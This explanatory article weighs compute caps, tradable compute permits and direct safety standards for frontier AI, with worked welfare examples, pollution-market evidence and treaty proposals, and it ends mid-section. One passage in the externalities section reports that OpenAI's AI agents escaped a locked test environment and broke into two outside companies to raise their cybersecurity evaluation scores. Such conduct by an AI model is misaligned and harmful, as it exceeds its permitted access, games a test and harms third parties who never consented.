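# Welfare and efficiency costs of compute caps on AI development compared with direct safety standards

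## Compute caps, permits and safety standards: what they are and how economists judge them

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation (compute) developers may use to train, study or run artificial intelligence (AI). A direct safety standard is a rule on how safely a developer must act, or how much risk it may create, regardless of how much compute it uses. A government that wants to slow or reshape the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI can use either or both. The cost of a cap is that it takes away compute that might have gone to harmless or valuable work. A standard does not limit compute, but it works only if somebody can tell safe conduct from unsafe.

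In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. People who agree on slowing down must still decide what kind of rule to use and what cost to accept.

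### What labs use compute for, and why regulators can reach it

An AI lab spends compute on capability research, which makes models stronger, on safety research, which studies how models fail and how to prevent it, and on inference, which is running finished models. Capability research includes large training runs, the experiments that precede them and, now that labs automate part of their own work, the AI systems that write research code. Inference for customers brings in revenue. Largely the same chips can do all three, so counting a lab's chips does not show how the lab uses them, and one use can easily be passed off as another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a forecasting group, describes how a lab could have an outside company use the lab's models to generate training data and send it back, so that compute recorded as serving customers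 helps train the lab's next model.

Compute still attracts regulators because they can control access to it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a state can deny them to a user. Regulators can also count operations and chip-hours. A few firms dominate the key steps of production: chip design, fabrication, and making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because they are information, so copying them costs almost nothing and one person's use does not stop another's.

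This is an argument that compute can be governed, which is a weaker claim than that a cap is wise. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, differed considerably on which uses of compute governance they would want. The properties are also less reliable than a short list makes them seem. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips have rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close that route with a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve such companies to identify their end users, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

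*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found no standard method for measuring the compute used to develop a model. It favors counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that total, whereas the European Union's AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure predates the large reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, that are now a normal stage of training. A cap on the main run alone would therefore miss much of the compute now used.

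### The instruments

A total cap sets an absolute limit on compute, for one lab or a whole country, and for all uses or just one. The bluntest way to impose it is to limit supply. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would move toward that approach.

A share cap limits one use to a fraction of a lab's compute. A compute floor reserves a minimum share for customers or for safety research, which caps whatever is left. A floor of 100% for customers leaves nothing for training, so it amounts to a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests floors of 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. If a lab under those floors doubles its fleet from one million chips to two million, its allowance for capability research grows from 50,000 chips to 100,000, whereas a total cap on capability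 research would have held it at 50,000. Safety research can also yield discoveries that make models stronger. Nobody has measured this effect, but the AI Futures Project's own modelling assumes that the safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of direct capability research would, which doubles the effective allowance.

A compute permit is a right to use a set amount of capped compute. If holders may sell their permits, the government sets the total amount of compute and the market determines who uses it. Under a compute tax, the government instead adds a fixed charge to each unit of compute, and each lab decides how much to use at the higher price.

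Direct safety standards prescribe either steps or results. A procedural standard prescribes steps, such as testing a model before release, admitting outside auditors, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft. A risk ceiling limits the assessed probability of catastrophe per period and lets the developer choose how to stay below the limit. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month, where the assessed risk is a weighted average of estimates from several outside assessors.

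Some proposals impose waiting periods instead of limiting compute. Under one option from the AI Futures Project, labs could use a model to assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, includes "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI among five principles for legislation. In practice, this could mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a delay restricts what a lab may do with a capable model, regardless of how much compute the lab has.

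### Caps and thresholds

Existing law mostly uses compute thresholds, which resemble caps but trigger duties instead of limiting compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so roughly a thousand of them would take a year to reach 10^25. The US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and required companies above it to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

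Neither law capped compute. A developer could exceed the European threshold a hundredfold and still comply if it carried out the required duties. Heim and Koessler think thresholds should be used this way, as an easy first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that the precautions those models need should then be decided on better evidence.

A compute threshold becomes a cap when the law forbids exceeding it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create such a cap. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating with clear rules. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, the pause would forbid training or modifying systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, except to disable them or remove dangerous capabilities,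 and the government would adjust the threshold every year. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that the bill stayed in committee through the autumn and that Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027. No enacted law that caps a lab's compute had been found by early December 2026.

The difference between a fixed compute threshold and a fixed cap widens over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every twenty months. As compute grows, a fixed threshold applies the same duties to more models, while a fixed cap holds labs further below the amount of compute they would have chosen.

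### Externalities, welfare and the loss from a cap

Economists justify regulation by pointing to an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Risk alone is not sufficient, because a lab that bore all the consequences of its own mistakes would have reason enough to take care. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an externality that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither firm had a say in OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation. In a catastrophe, outsiders would bear far more of the harm, because a company can lose no more than it is worth.

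Economists weigh the harm a rule prevents against the value it destroys. They usually picture the lost value using marginal value, which is what one more unit of compute is worth to its user. A lab does its most valuable work first, so on a graph with compute along the bottom, the marginal value line slopes down. The lab keeps adding compute until the line meets the price. In a hypothetical example, a lab uses 100 units at a price of 10 per unit, and each unit it gives up raises the marginal value of the remaining compute by 0.1. A cap of 80 units then binds, because the lab would pay up to 12 for the next unit but isn't allowed to use it. The loss is the area of the triangle between the value line and the price line from 80 to 100 units, which is ½ × 20 × 2 = 20. In general, when the line falls by *b* per unit and the cap removes *x* units, the loss is ½*bx*², so doubling the cut quadruples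 the loss.

Suppose each unit also imposes an expected harm of 3 on outsiders, which is the damage from an accident multiplied by how much the unit raises the chance of one.

| Units removed by the cap | Harm avoided | Value lost (the triangle) | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | +45 |
| 40 | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| 60 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
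| 80 | 240 | 320 | −80 |

Welfare is the sum of all gains minus all losses, including the risk to third parties. Here it peaks at a cut of 30 units, where the last unit removed was worth 3 more to the lab than its price and did 3 of harm to others. A tax of 3 per unit would lead the lab to make the same cut without a cap. The lab would also pay 210 in tax on its remaining 70 units, but economists treat that sum as a transfer, so only the 45 counts as a loss.

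Efficiency is a narrower test. A rule is efficient if it achieves a given cut in risk at the least cost, whether or not the cut was worth making. The cap in the bottom row of the table would leave people worse off overall even if there were no cheaper way to avoid 240 of harm. An inefficient rule may still raise welfare if the risk it removes is large enough, which is why people who think catastrophe is likely are often less concerned about inefficiency.

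The triangle is also a lower bound on the value lost to labs, because it is calculated as if they give up only their least valuable compute. When each lab has its own limit, one may abandon important work while another continues trivial work. Permit trading is meant to prevent this. Using the triangle to measure the loss to society also assumes that compute is worth the same to society as to the lab, which is false when others profit from the lab's discoveries or when the lab mainly wants to overtake a rival.

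### Regulating the input or the harm

A compute cap regulates an input instead of the harm people care about, and the cost of that substitution depends on how closely compute and harm move together. Suppose that half of the lab's 100 units now carry an expected harm of 6 each and the other half carry none, while both halves are equally valuable to the lab. The average harm per unit is still 3. Under a total cap of 70, the lab trims 15 units from each half, which avoids 90 of harm and loses 45 of value, as before. A rule that removes 15 units from the harmful half alone avoids the same 90 of harm but loses only 22.5 of value. The cap loses twice as much value because half of the units it removes are harmless.

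Compute seems only loosely linked to risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm, because some models trained with a great deal of compute may be of little concern and some small ones may be dangerous. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. A cap on total compute can even discourage safer methods. The AI Futures Project imagines labs switching to safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. A ceiling on risk would reward that switch, but under a cap on total compute it would use up the allowance ten times faster.

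All of this assumes that a regulator can identify the harmful half. In the example, targeting that half saves 22.5, so the crude cap is better if telling the two halves apart costs more than that, or if labs can simply relabel harmful work as harmless. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to have great difficulty separating safety research from capability research, since the labs know more than the regulator does and most projects mix the two. It proposes making labs publish nearly everything they produce with the compute reserved for safety, so that competitors also get any capability gains. But labs would then keep their best code out of safety experiments, and the results would be less relevant to the systems they actually run. Catastrophic risk is even harder to measure, because there is no track record from which to estimate its frequency and the companies under assessment would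 have a strong incentive to press the assessors for a low number.

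## The case for tradable compute permits

A regulator that caps total compute has to divide it among labs without knowing what it is worth to each. Asking them does little to help, since every lab gains by exaggerating its needs. The economic case for tradable permits is that the regulator does not need this information, because labs will buy permits from one another and so move compute to where it is worth most.

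The idea of tradable permits comes from pollution control. In *Pollution, Property and Prices*, Dales (1968) proposed "markets in pollution rights". Economists had already proved that markets could, in principle, deal with externalities. Kenneth Arrow's version of the proof, described by Montgomery (1972) in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, needs a separate market for every combination of a harm, the person who causes it and the person who suffers it. Arrow was pessimistic about this because each market would have one buyer and one seller, and so no competition. A permit, by contrast, is a single commodity that every polluter needs. According to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed in 1971 that a uniform pollution tax is cost-effective, and Montgomery showed the same for a permit market a year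 later.

### How trading lowers the cost of a cap

Suppose one more unit of compute is worth 50 to lab A and 10 to lab B. Moving a unit from B to A adds 40 in value without changing total compute. The loss from a cap is therefore smallest when this marginal value is the same for every lab. Tradable permits let labs act on differences in marginal value that the regulator can't see. In this example, B will sell A a permit at any price between 10 and 50. When all labs face the same permit price, each adjusts its compute until its marginal value equals that price, so marginal values become equal across labs. As Tietenberg (2003) puts it, permits in a competitive market flow towards their highest-valued use, and both parties to each trade gain.

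Suppose the marginal value of compute, net of chip and electricity costs, is 100 − *q* for lab A and 60 − *q* for lab B, where *q* is the number of units the lab already uses. Without a cap, A uses 100 units and B uses 60. The government then caps the total at 100 and gives each lab 50 permits.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units used without a cap | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Units under an equal split | 50 | 50 | 100 |
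| Value lost under an equal split | 1,250 | 50 | 1,300 |
| Units after trading | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Value lost after trading | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Paid (+) or received (−) for permits | +600 | −600 | 0 |
| Net loss after trading | 1,050 | −150 | 900 |

A buys 20 permits at a price of 30, where the two labs' marginal values are equal. Those permits are worth 800 to A, which pays 600, and 400 to B, which receives 600. Each lab is therefore 200 better off than under the equal split, and the loss from the cap falls by 400. B is also better off than it was without any cap.

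A regulator who knew both value lines could have assigned 70 and 30 units directly, but it would have to recalculate the split whenever the lines moved. If a discovery raised the value of every unit to A by 20, the best split would become 80 and 20, and the labs would reach it by trading, at a new price of 40. A tax of 30 per unit would also have produced the original 70/30 split. After the discovery, however, A would expand to 90 units under the same tax and the total would rise to 120, whereas under permits the total would stay at 100 and only the price would change.

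The saving from trading depends on how much the labs differ. In this example, it equals a quarter of the square of the gap between the two labs' marginal values at the starting split, so halving the gap would cut the saving by three-quarters. If the labs were identical, an equal split would already minimize costs and trading would save nothing.

The starting allocation affects who pays whom, but not where the compute ends up. If the government gave all 100 permits to A, A would sell 30 of them to B, and if it gave them all to B, B would sell 70 to A. At a price of 30, the permits are worth 3,000, more than seven times what trading saves, so the labs would probably fight much harder over who receives the permits than over whether they may sell them. An auction would send the 3,000 to the government.

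This reasoning fails if a lab bids high to beat a rival or buys permits to keep them from one. It also depends on a unit of compute being equally dangerous whichever lab uses it. If each unit did 20 more harm when used by A than by B, moving 20 units to A would add 400 of harm, which would cancel the whole gain from trade.

### Permits weighted by risk

One answer to that last problem is to make riskier developers use more permits for the same amount of compute. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published in February 2026 by Harvard Kennedy School fellow Joel Christoph, proposes a system of this kind. A regulator would first define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over a given period and auction tradable permits. Independent evaluations would help set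 a risk multiplier for each developer, so a lab with strong safeguards and low potential for misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute than a lab with weak safeguards.

Christoph gives no figures, but the two labs from before can show how a multiplier might work. Suppose the regulator auctions 100 permits, and evaluators give B a multiplier of 1 and A a multiplier of 2, so each unit of A's compute requires two permits. The permit price settles at 32. A buys 72 permits and runs 36 units, and B runs 28. If A then improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1, the permit price falls to 30 and A runs 70 units. The value A keeps after paying for permits rises from 648 to 2,450, so A would spend up to 1,802 on the improvement even if it cared nothing about the harm to outsiders.

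This is an attractive feature, since an ordinary permit gives a lab no reason to make its compute safer. But with the multiplier, the regulator limits compute multiplied by estimated risk, rather than compute alone. Total compute therefore rises from 64 units to 100 when the evaluators change their view of A, even though the number of permits stays at 100. This is better than limiting compute if the estimates are good, but poor estimates would give the scheme the same weakness as a direct safety standard. A would then be just as willing to spend 1,802 on persuading the evaluators as on becoming safer. Christoph argues for regulating compute because it is a physical quantity, whereas judging a model's capabilities is partly subjective, and the multiplier brings back much of that subjectivity.

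Christoph relies on random audits with escalating penalties to make evasion cost more than compliance. If the permit price is 30 and audits catch one offence in ten, the fine would have to exceed 300 per unit of unpermitted compute to deter a lab that cares only about money. The fine would have to be larger if audits were rarer or permits more expensive.

He acknowledges that compute is not itself harm, so permits would be one layer among others, alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He also warns that regulators would have trouble defining a high-stakes run, that developers could split their work into pieces below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private innovation. He compares these problems to those of bank regulation, where riskier assets require more capital and banks try to game the risk weights,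 and concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than none. That conclusion is a judgment in a short opinion article, which contains no model or estimate of what the permits would save.

Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them. Others see permits as a way to share the income from AI. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include state-issued compute and robot permits in their survey of policies for an economy in which machines can do nearly all work. They expect a lasting fall in inequality only from policies that spread the returns on capital, including compute, across the population. An auction could contribute to this if the government paid out the proceeds in equal shares, because compute users would then fund an income for everyone.

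The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a larger permit scheme in a recommended scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, the participating countries limit growth in their compute and robot production to a factor of four a year. By 2032 the US cap stands at the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips and 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer expects a higher price and thinks the robot caps would be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. A per-person limit would cut China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on how many each country already has. Compute permits would raise the same kind of dispute between governments, and trading cannot settle it because the permits must be allocated before anyone can trade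 them.

### A permit market for inference alone

Christoph's permits apply to training. A 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed proposes a cap-and-trade system (a total cap with tradable permits) for consumer inference and leaves training uncapped. It argues that a cap on all compute would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to frontier research, whereas inference is a major source of revenue for AI companies and accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions. The proposal aims to save energy and to help universities and small companies that cannot compete on scale.

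Each year, the government would give free allowances, measured in units of electrical power, to companies above a certain amount of compute. Each company's allocation is *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is the number of operations it has been running, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an assistance factor that the government sets. Dividing *A* by the company's own power use per operation gives the number of operations it may run. If *C* is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark can carry on as before. A company that needs twice as much power per operation must halve its operations or buy allowances, while one that needs half as much can double its operations or sell the surplus. Companies may also save unused allowances for later years.

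This rewards efficient chips and software, but it limits computation only loosely, because the same power covers more operations as hardware improves. Because *O* follows actual use, a company that runs more this year can also receive a bigger allocation later.

The preprint proves two theorems about a single company choosing how much inference compute, *x*, to use in a year. More compute reduces the model's error, which the preprint writes as 1/*x*^*k*, and each unit costs *a*. The company wants the lowest sum of error and cost. Without regulation, the first theorem shows, it uses

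*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

In the second theorem the company can also buy or sell allowances at a fixed price *b*. Using a unit now means giving up the chance to sell the allowance for it, so the full cost of a unit rises from *a* to *a* + *b*, and the company uses

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

That amount is smaller whenever *b* is above zero. For example, with *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

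The algebra is correct, but the answer doesn't depend on the allowance *F*. The company uses 7.1 units whether the government gives it allowances for 5 units or for 10. The price alone reduces its use, exactly as a tax of *b* would. In an actual market, the price would depend on the cap. If every company were like this one and received allowances for 10 units, they would all want to sell and none would want to buy, so the price would drop to zero and each company would go back to using 10 units.

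The preprint also shows that a company can end up better off than it was without the cap if its allowance is large enough. With the numbers above, the allowance must cover more than about 8.3 units. But other companies pay whatever a company earns by selling allowances. Before the cap, each company was already using the amount of compute that suited it best, so the cap can't make all of them better off by the preprint's measure.

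These results don't bear on safety, because the economic model includes no accidents or misuse and its only measure of performance is the AI model's error. A cap on consumer inference could even speed up capability research, since data centres could use the chips they can no longer use for customers to train models instead.

### What trading has saved in pollution markets

Congress created the US Acid Rain Program in 1990 to halve power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions from 1980 levels. From 1995, the 110 dirtiest plants had to hold one allowance for each ton they emitted, and in 2000 the rule was extended to all fossil-fuel plants above a modest size. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply, often by switching to low-sulphur coal, could sell allowances to plants with higher costs.

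By 1997 an allowance cost about $100, whereas estimates made when Congress was writing the law had put the cost of removing a ton as high as $1,500. Senior US officials credited trading with the difference, but Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, found that other changes deserved most of the credit. Cheaper fuel had lowered the cost of removing a ton by about $200, and technical improvements had lowered it by almost another $50. Plants would also have been able to benefit from these changes under a uniform limit on each plant's emission rate, which would have left them free to choose how to comply.

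They estimated that trading itself could save $784 million a year once the program covered all plants, or about 43% of the cost of the uniform limit. (Dollar figures for savings and damages here are in 1995 dollars.) Compared with a law that forced plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, the saving would have been almost $1.6 billion. The estimated benefit of a permit market therefore roughly doubles when the alternative is a rigid rule instead of a flexible one. Comparing compute permits with a badly designed safety standard will overstate the benefit of permits in the same way.

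The $784 million was a forecast for a market that worked perfectly. In the first year, plants spent $280 million more than they needed to for the reductions they achieved, and in the second year the excess was $339 million. Carlson and colleagues think companies needed time to get used to the market. They also point to state regulators who protected coal miners' jobs by approving the cost of scrubbers in advance while leaving it uncertain whether they would approve the cost of other methods.

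In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) modelled the choices of 761 coal-fired generating units in 2002, when the program was fully running. They estimated that trading saved about $200 million that year compared with a uniform standard that produced the same total emissions. Carlson and colleagues had predicted nearly four times as much, and another forecast from 2000 had predicted $1.92 billion a year. Chan and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. The units were still emitting 40% more than their 2002 allocations, so the uniform standard in the comparison was fairly lenient, and the estimate leaves out the benefit of saving allowances for later. But their estimate rests on observed behaviour, and its gap from the earlier predictions is a reason to treat forecasts of the gains from compute trading with caution.

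The gains also depend on setting the cap at a sensible level. Christoph writes that the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005 with too many permits, prices crashed, and critics said the experiment had failed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and he reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Some of that fall might have happened without the market.

In the two-lab example, the permit price falls from 30 with 100 permits to 5 with 150, and to zero with 160 or more, because the labs then have all the permits they can use. A compute regulator that overestimated demand would risk the same fall in price. But demand for training compute has grown so fast that the more likely mistake is a cap that becomes much tighter than anyone intended, with a sharp rise in price. A rule for raising the cap each year, like the factor of four in *AI 2040*, would help only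 if it roughly tracked what the regulator was trying to control.

### Why a ton of sulphur is a better target than a unit of compute

Christoph compares metering compute to measuring emissions at a smokestack, which is fair as far as measurement goes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the strengths of training compute that developers can estimate it before they build a model and that the data centre's operator may be able to verify it. But a ton of sulphur dioxide is already part of the harm, because it forms fine particles that sicken or kill some of the people who breathe them in. Chan and colleagues could trace these effects for each power plant, using a model of how its emissions change air quality, how many people they reach and how much they raise the risk of death.

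Even with sulphur, the location of the emissions mattered. Trading moved allowances from plants in sparsely populated western areas to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damages in 2002 were $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher than if each plant had used only its own allocation and any allowances it had saved. They warn against comparing this with the $200 million saving to conclude that trading did more harm than good, because the damage figure covers every plant in the program and the saving covers only 761 units. Health damages were slightly lower under trading than under the uniform standard.

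In principle, a regulator can correct for location by requiring more allowances per ton from plants whose emissions do more damage. Christoph's risk multiplier applies the same correction to compute. For sulphur, the weights could come from air-quality models and mortality studies. Frontier AI has no comparable models or studies, so the weights would rest on evaluators' judgment. If that judgment were reliable, a limit on assessed risk might be much cheaper than a plain cap.

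The harm from a unit of compute also depends on what happens after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls training compute a weak predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how a model spreads or how people use it. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the software built around a model and the compute used to run it. A permit for high-stakes training would cover neither. Heim and Koessler favour using compute as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny. A plain compute permit relies more heavily on the measure, because it charges every covered unit the same price regardless of what closer scrutiny finds.

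Innovation can also weaken a compute cap. A high price for sulphur allowances encourages research that the public wants, because a cheaper way to cut emissions lowers a power plant's costs without making the air dirtier. A high compute price, however, encourages labs to find algorithms that get the same capability from fewer operations. If the danger comes from capability, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold it in check.

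## The case for a fixed limit that cannot be traded

A permit market allocates compute to whoever will pay most for it. Supporters of a fixed limit think this is the wrong way to allocate it for the most advanced AI, because the highest bidder may be the lab preparing the most dangerous training run. Their international proposals therefore cap the size of a single run, and no developer can buy the right to exceed the cap.

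### Three international proposals

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) presents a treaty, drafted with Akash Wasil, that bans AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. States would have to stop everyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using such systems. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, recommends the same cap and describes it as "around the size of ChatGPT". Read literally, the treaty would also take existing models out of service, since GPT-4 had already been trained with more than 10^25 operations.

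*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning training runs above the limit everywhere except in one internationally supported laboratory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Member states would order cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to block runs above the limit. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier models safe. Members would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries.

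Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed of the three drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Their agreement would start with the United States and China and could last for decades.

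| | Miotti | Hausenloy and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Systems above 10^24 operations; human-level AI of any size | Training above 10^24 outside the shared laboratory | Training above 10^24; further training of existing models above 10^23 |
| Supervised | Systems from 10^21 to 10^24 | Runs above a lower threshold, with no figure given | Training from 10^22 to 10^24 |
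| Enforcer | Member states, which also promise to negotiate an international agency | Member states, through cloud providers | A US–China council, a technical body and national agencies |
| Still legal | Smaller systems; supervised ones that meet safety rules | Narrow AI for particular tasks | Running existing models; smaller runs; exempted uses such as medical technology |

The third draft would give states 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the supervised range begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A group with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily enter the supervised range but could not practically reach the banned one. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately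 owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

For any run in the supervised range, the developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and use only approved techniques. It would also need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A week's work on such a cluster could therefore require the consent of two rival governments.

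The choice of 10^24 is a judgment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. It lists 10^27 under Miotti's name, a thousand times the figure in his 2023 treaty. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study.

### When the last unit costs more than any buyer would pay

Supporters of a fixed limit expect harm to jump suddenly once AI passes some level of capability, and nobody knows how much training would reach it. On this view, a cap that is slightly too high could do far more damage than it would if each unit of compute did the same small amount of harm. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they set a low cap on compute. They also want to stop before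 anyone has trained a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to control inference as well as training.

Suppose a lab would gain $10 billion by increasing its largest run from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and that this increase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the lab's gain. A permit price would not include the harm to outsiders. Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis of regulation under uncertainty supports fixing the quantity when harm rises steeply enough.

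On these assumptions, the efficiency of the market hardly matters. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They say bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

But the conclusion depends heavily on the odds of disaster. If they were 1 in 100,000 in the example, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the run would be worth doing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is evidence of widespread worry about where AI is heading, but it does not measure the risk of the next tenfold increase in training compute.

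If harm rises steeply with compute, that is also an argument for a strict cap, with or without trading. The argument against trading is that it can concentrate compute. Suppose ten labs each hold permits for 10^24 operations, and a training run becomes dangerous at 5 × 10^24. Without trading, no lab can reach that threshold, but if nine sell their permits to the tenth, it can carry out a single run of 10^25 while total compute stays the same. Such sales are likely if labs value one large run more than ten small ones, as those competing to build the strongest model tend to do.

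A government could prevent this by allowing trade while also capping each run. *AI 2040* has both a permit market and controls on frontier development. The remaining worry is that a lab could buy enough compute to run many more experiments and find better algorithms. But the treaties have that weakness even without a market, since a cap on each run does not stop a lab from doing a thousand runs just below it.

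If nobody knows where danger begins, the shared laboratory in MAGIC could pass that point too. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the laboratory would have no rival to beat and could stop whenever it failed to prove a model safe. That protection depends on the institution's restraint, since the cap does not apply to it. They also concede that putting research in one place could slow progress on safety, because several groups would probably try more approaches.

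### A limit that rivals can check

Countries that distrust each other need rules whose violations they can prove. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a word like "dangerous". Inspectors can check a compute limit by counting chips, measuring a data centre's power use and rerunning a sample of its work. Under a risk ceiling, each government would have to trust the other's estimate of how likely its own models were to cause a catastrophe.

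The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about domestic politics. A compute limit applies equally to every frontier lab, whereas a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that the assessors were biased. An official bribed to ignore illegal use of compute would also be easier to catch than one bribed to accept a generous risk estimate.

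Counting operations is still harder than counting warheads. Miotti's treaty counts operations at 32-bit precision, while Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number, whichever is higher, so the same run could be legal under one 10^24 limit and illegal under the other. Developers could also split a banned run into parts that each comply, and inspectors would miss it unless they added up compute across clusters and over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds that proposed limits on the connections between chips may soon lose their effect, because Google DeepMind researchers have shown how to train large models with far less communication.

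Controlling what chips can do is one way to avoid policing individual training runs. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause" in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that run an approved model, for example by building its weights into the circuit. States would phase out older training chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. To evade the pause and train a model well beyond current ones, a state would need to run hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years while persuading everyone that the chips were doing something else. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

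The treaties also contain rules that inspectors cannot check by counting. Scher and colleagues would ban research that significantly advances general AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduces the compute needed to develop it. Officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" and "dramatically", and which medical or self-driving projects could exceed the cap. The proposed checks on research include interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work and auditors inside companies. The claim that a fixed limit is easy to verify is therefore much stronger for the training cap than for the rest of the agreement.

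### A pause, compute floors and a research lag

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a domestic version that would start with the simplest rule and move to more demanding ones as the government learns to enforce them.

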